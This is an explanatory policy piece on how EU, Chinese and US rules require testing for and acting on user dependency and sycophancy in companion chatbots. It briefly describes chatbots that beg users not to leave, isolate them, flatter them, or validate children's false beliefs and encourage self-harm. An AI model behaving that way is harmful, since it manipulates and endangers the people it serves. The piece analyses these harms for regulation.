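Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from offering AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause them significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to the same effect. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that begged users not to leave and so led some of them to give up their friends. A regulator would have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, which would be difficult if the chatbot was merely warm and always available. The ban applies whether or not a company tests for dependency, so a company that doesn't test might break the law without knowing it.

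For the most capable general-purpose models, the act requires developers to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Each signatory must set its own limit for acceptable risk in advance, and may release a model only if the risk is below that limit. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the act's rules on these models.

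The code requires every signatory to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. But it describes manipulation mainly as a strategic attempt to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people, and a chatbot that gradually isolates a widower isn't acting strategically. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably include dependency. If it doesn't, the code won't require it to hold back a product that scores badly on a dependency test.

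China has gone further than the others on dependency. Its measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, treat emotional dependence as a harm in its own right and require companies to submit security assessments. In the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed banning services designed to replace social contact or make users dependent. The draft would also require providers to assess users' dependence, intervene when users showed signs of addiction, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

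Under the draft, a provider would carry out a security assessment when it launched a service and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover how long people used the service and how the provider identified and helped users at high risk. Regulators could suspend a provider that refused to correct its faults.

This approach covers the user as well as the chatbot's replies, which most tests by American developers don't. But to judge how dependent someone is, a company has to monitor their most private conversations. The assessments go to an authority that also censors political speech, so users have reason to worry about how else it might use what it receives. Providers that must submit an assessment don't have to reach a particular score for dependency.

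### Which duties apply to dependency

The table covers harm from dependency only. Several of these rules impose stronger duties for other risks.

| Rule | Test? | Disclose? | Act on results? | Hold back a failed product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter (not binding) | Yes | Yes, before rollout | Yes, including recall | Implied, with no threshold |
| US consumer and product liability law | No express duty | Yes, by warning of known risks and not misleading people | Yes, by taking reasonable care | Only if a court orders it |
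| California's SB 243 | No | Only that the chatbot is an AI | Only break reminders for minors | No |
| New York's companion law | No | Only that the chatbot is an AI | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | No express duty | No | Yes, if the system breaks the ban | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | If the company treats dependency as a systemic risk | To the regulator, on the same condition | On the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
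| China's measures | Through security assessments | To the regulator | Yes | Regulators can suspend a service |

Of the protections in this table, general consumer law is the strongest for an ordinary adult in California, but also the slowest. A plaintiff may wait years for a verdict, while a company can release a new model every month. General law is flexible enough to cover kinds of flattery that legislators didn't anticipate, but a company can't know in advance what test score a jury would find acceptable.

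The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't change what the law requires. But if a statute required a written threshold for dependency, the auditors that companies are hiring under the accord could check whether the companies had kept to it.

### Proposals to keep unsafe companions from children

California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064, that made sycophancy a reason to withhold a product. A company could have offered a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

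His objection was reasonable, given the wording. Any chatbot built on a language model can validate a false belief, and every developer can foresee this because its own tests show it. More thorough testing would therefore give a company more evidence that its product was illegal. The GUARD Act, which U.S. senators introduced later that month, would ban AI companions for minors. Regulators would not have to choose a test, but teenagers would lose access even to well-designed companions that help them.

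A narrower bill could borrow from the EU code and the attorneys general's letter. It could require a company to test each new version with simulated teenagers, set a limit on the failure rate in advance, and send the result to a regulator before launch. A version that exceeded the limit would stay off teenagers' accounts unless the company showed that the version already in use was worse. Legislators could have an agency write the test and update the prompts as models change.
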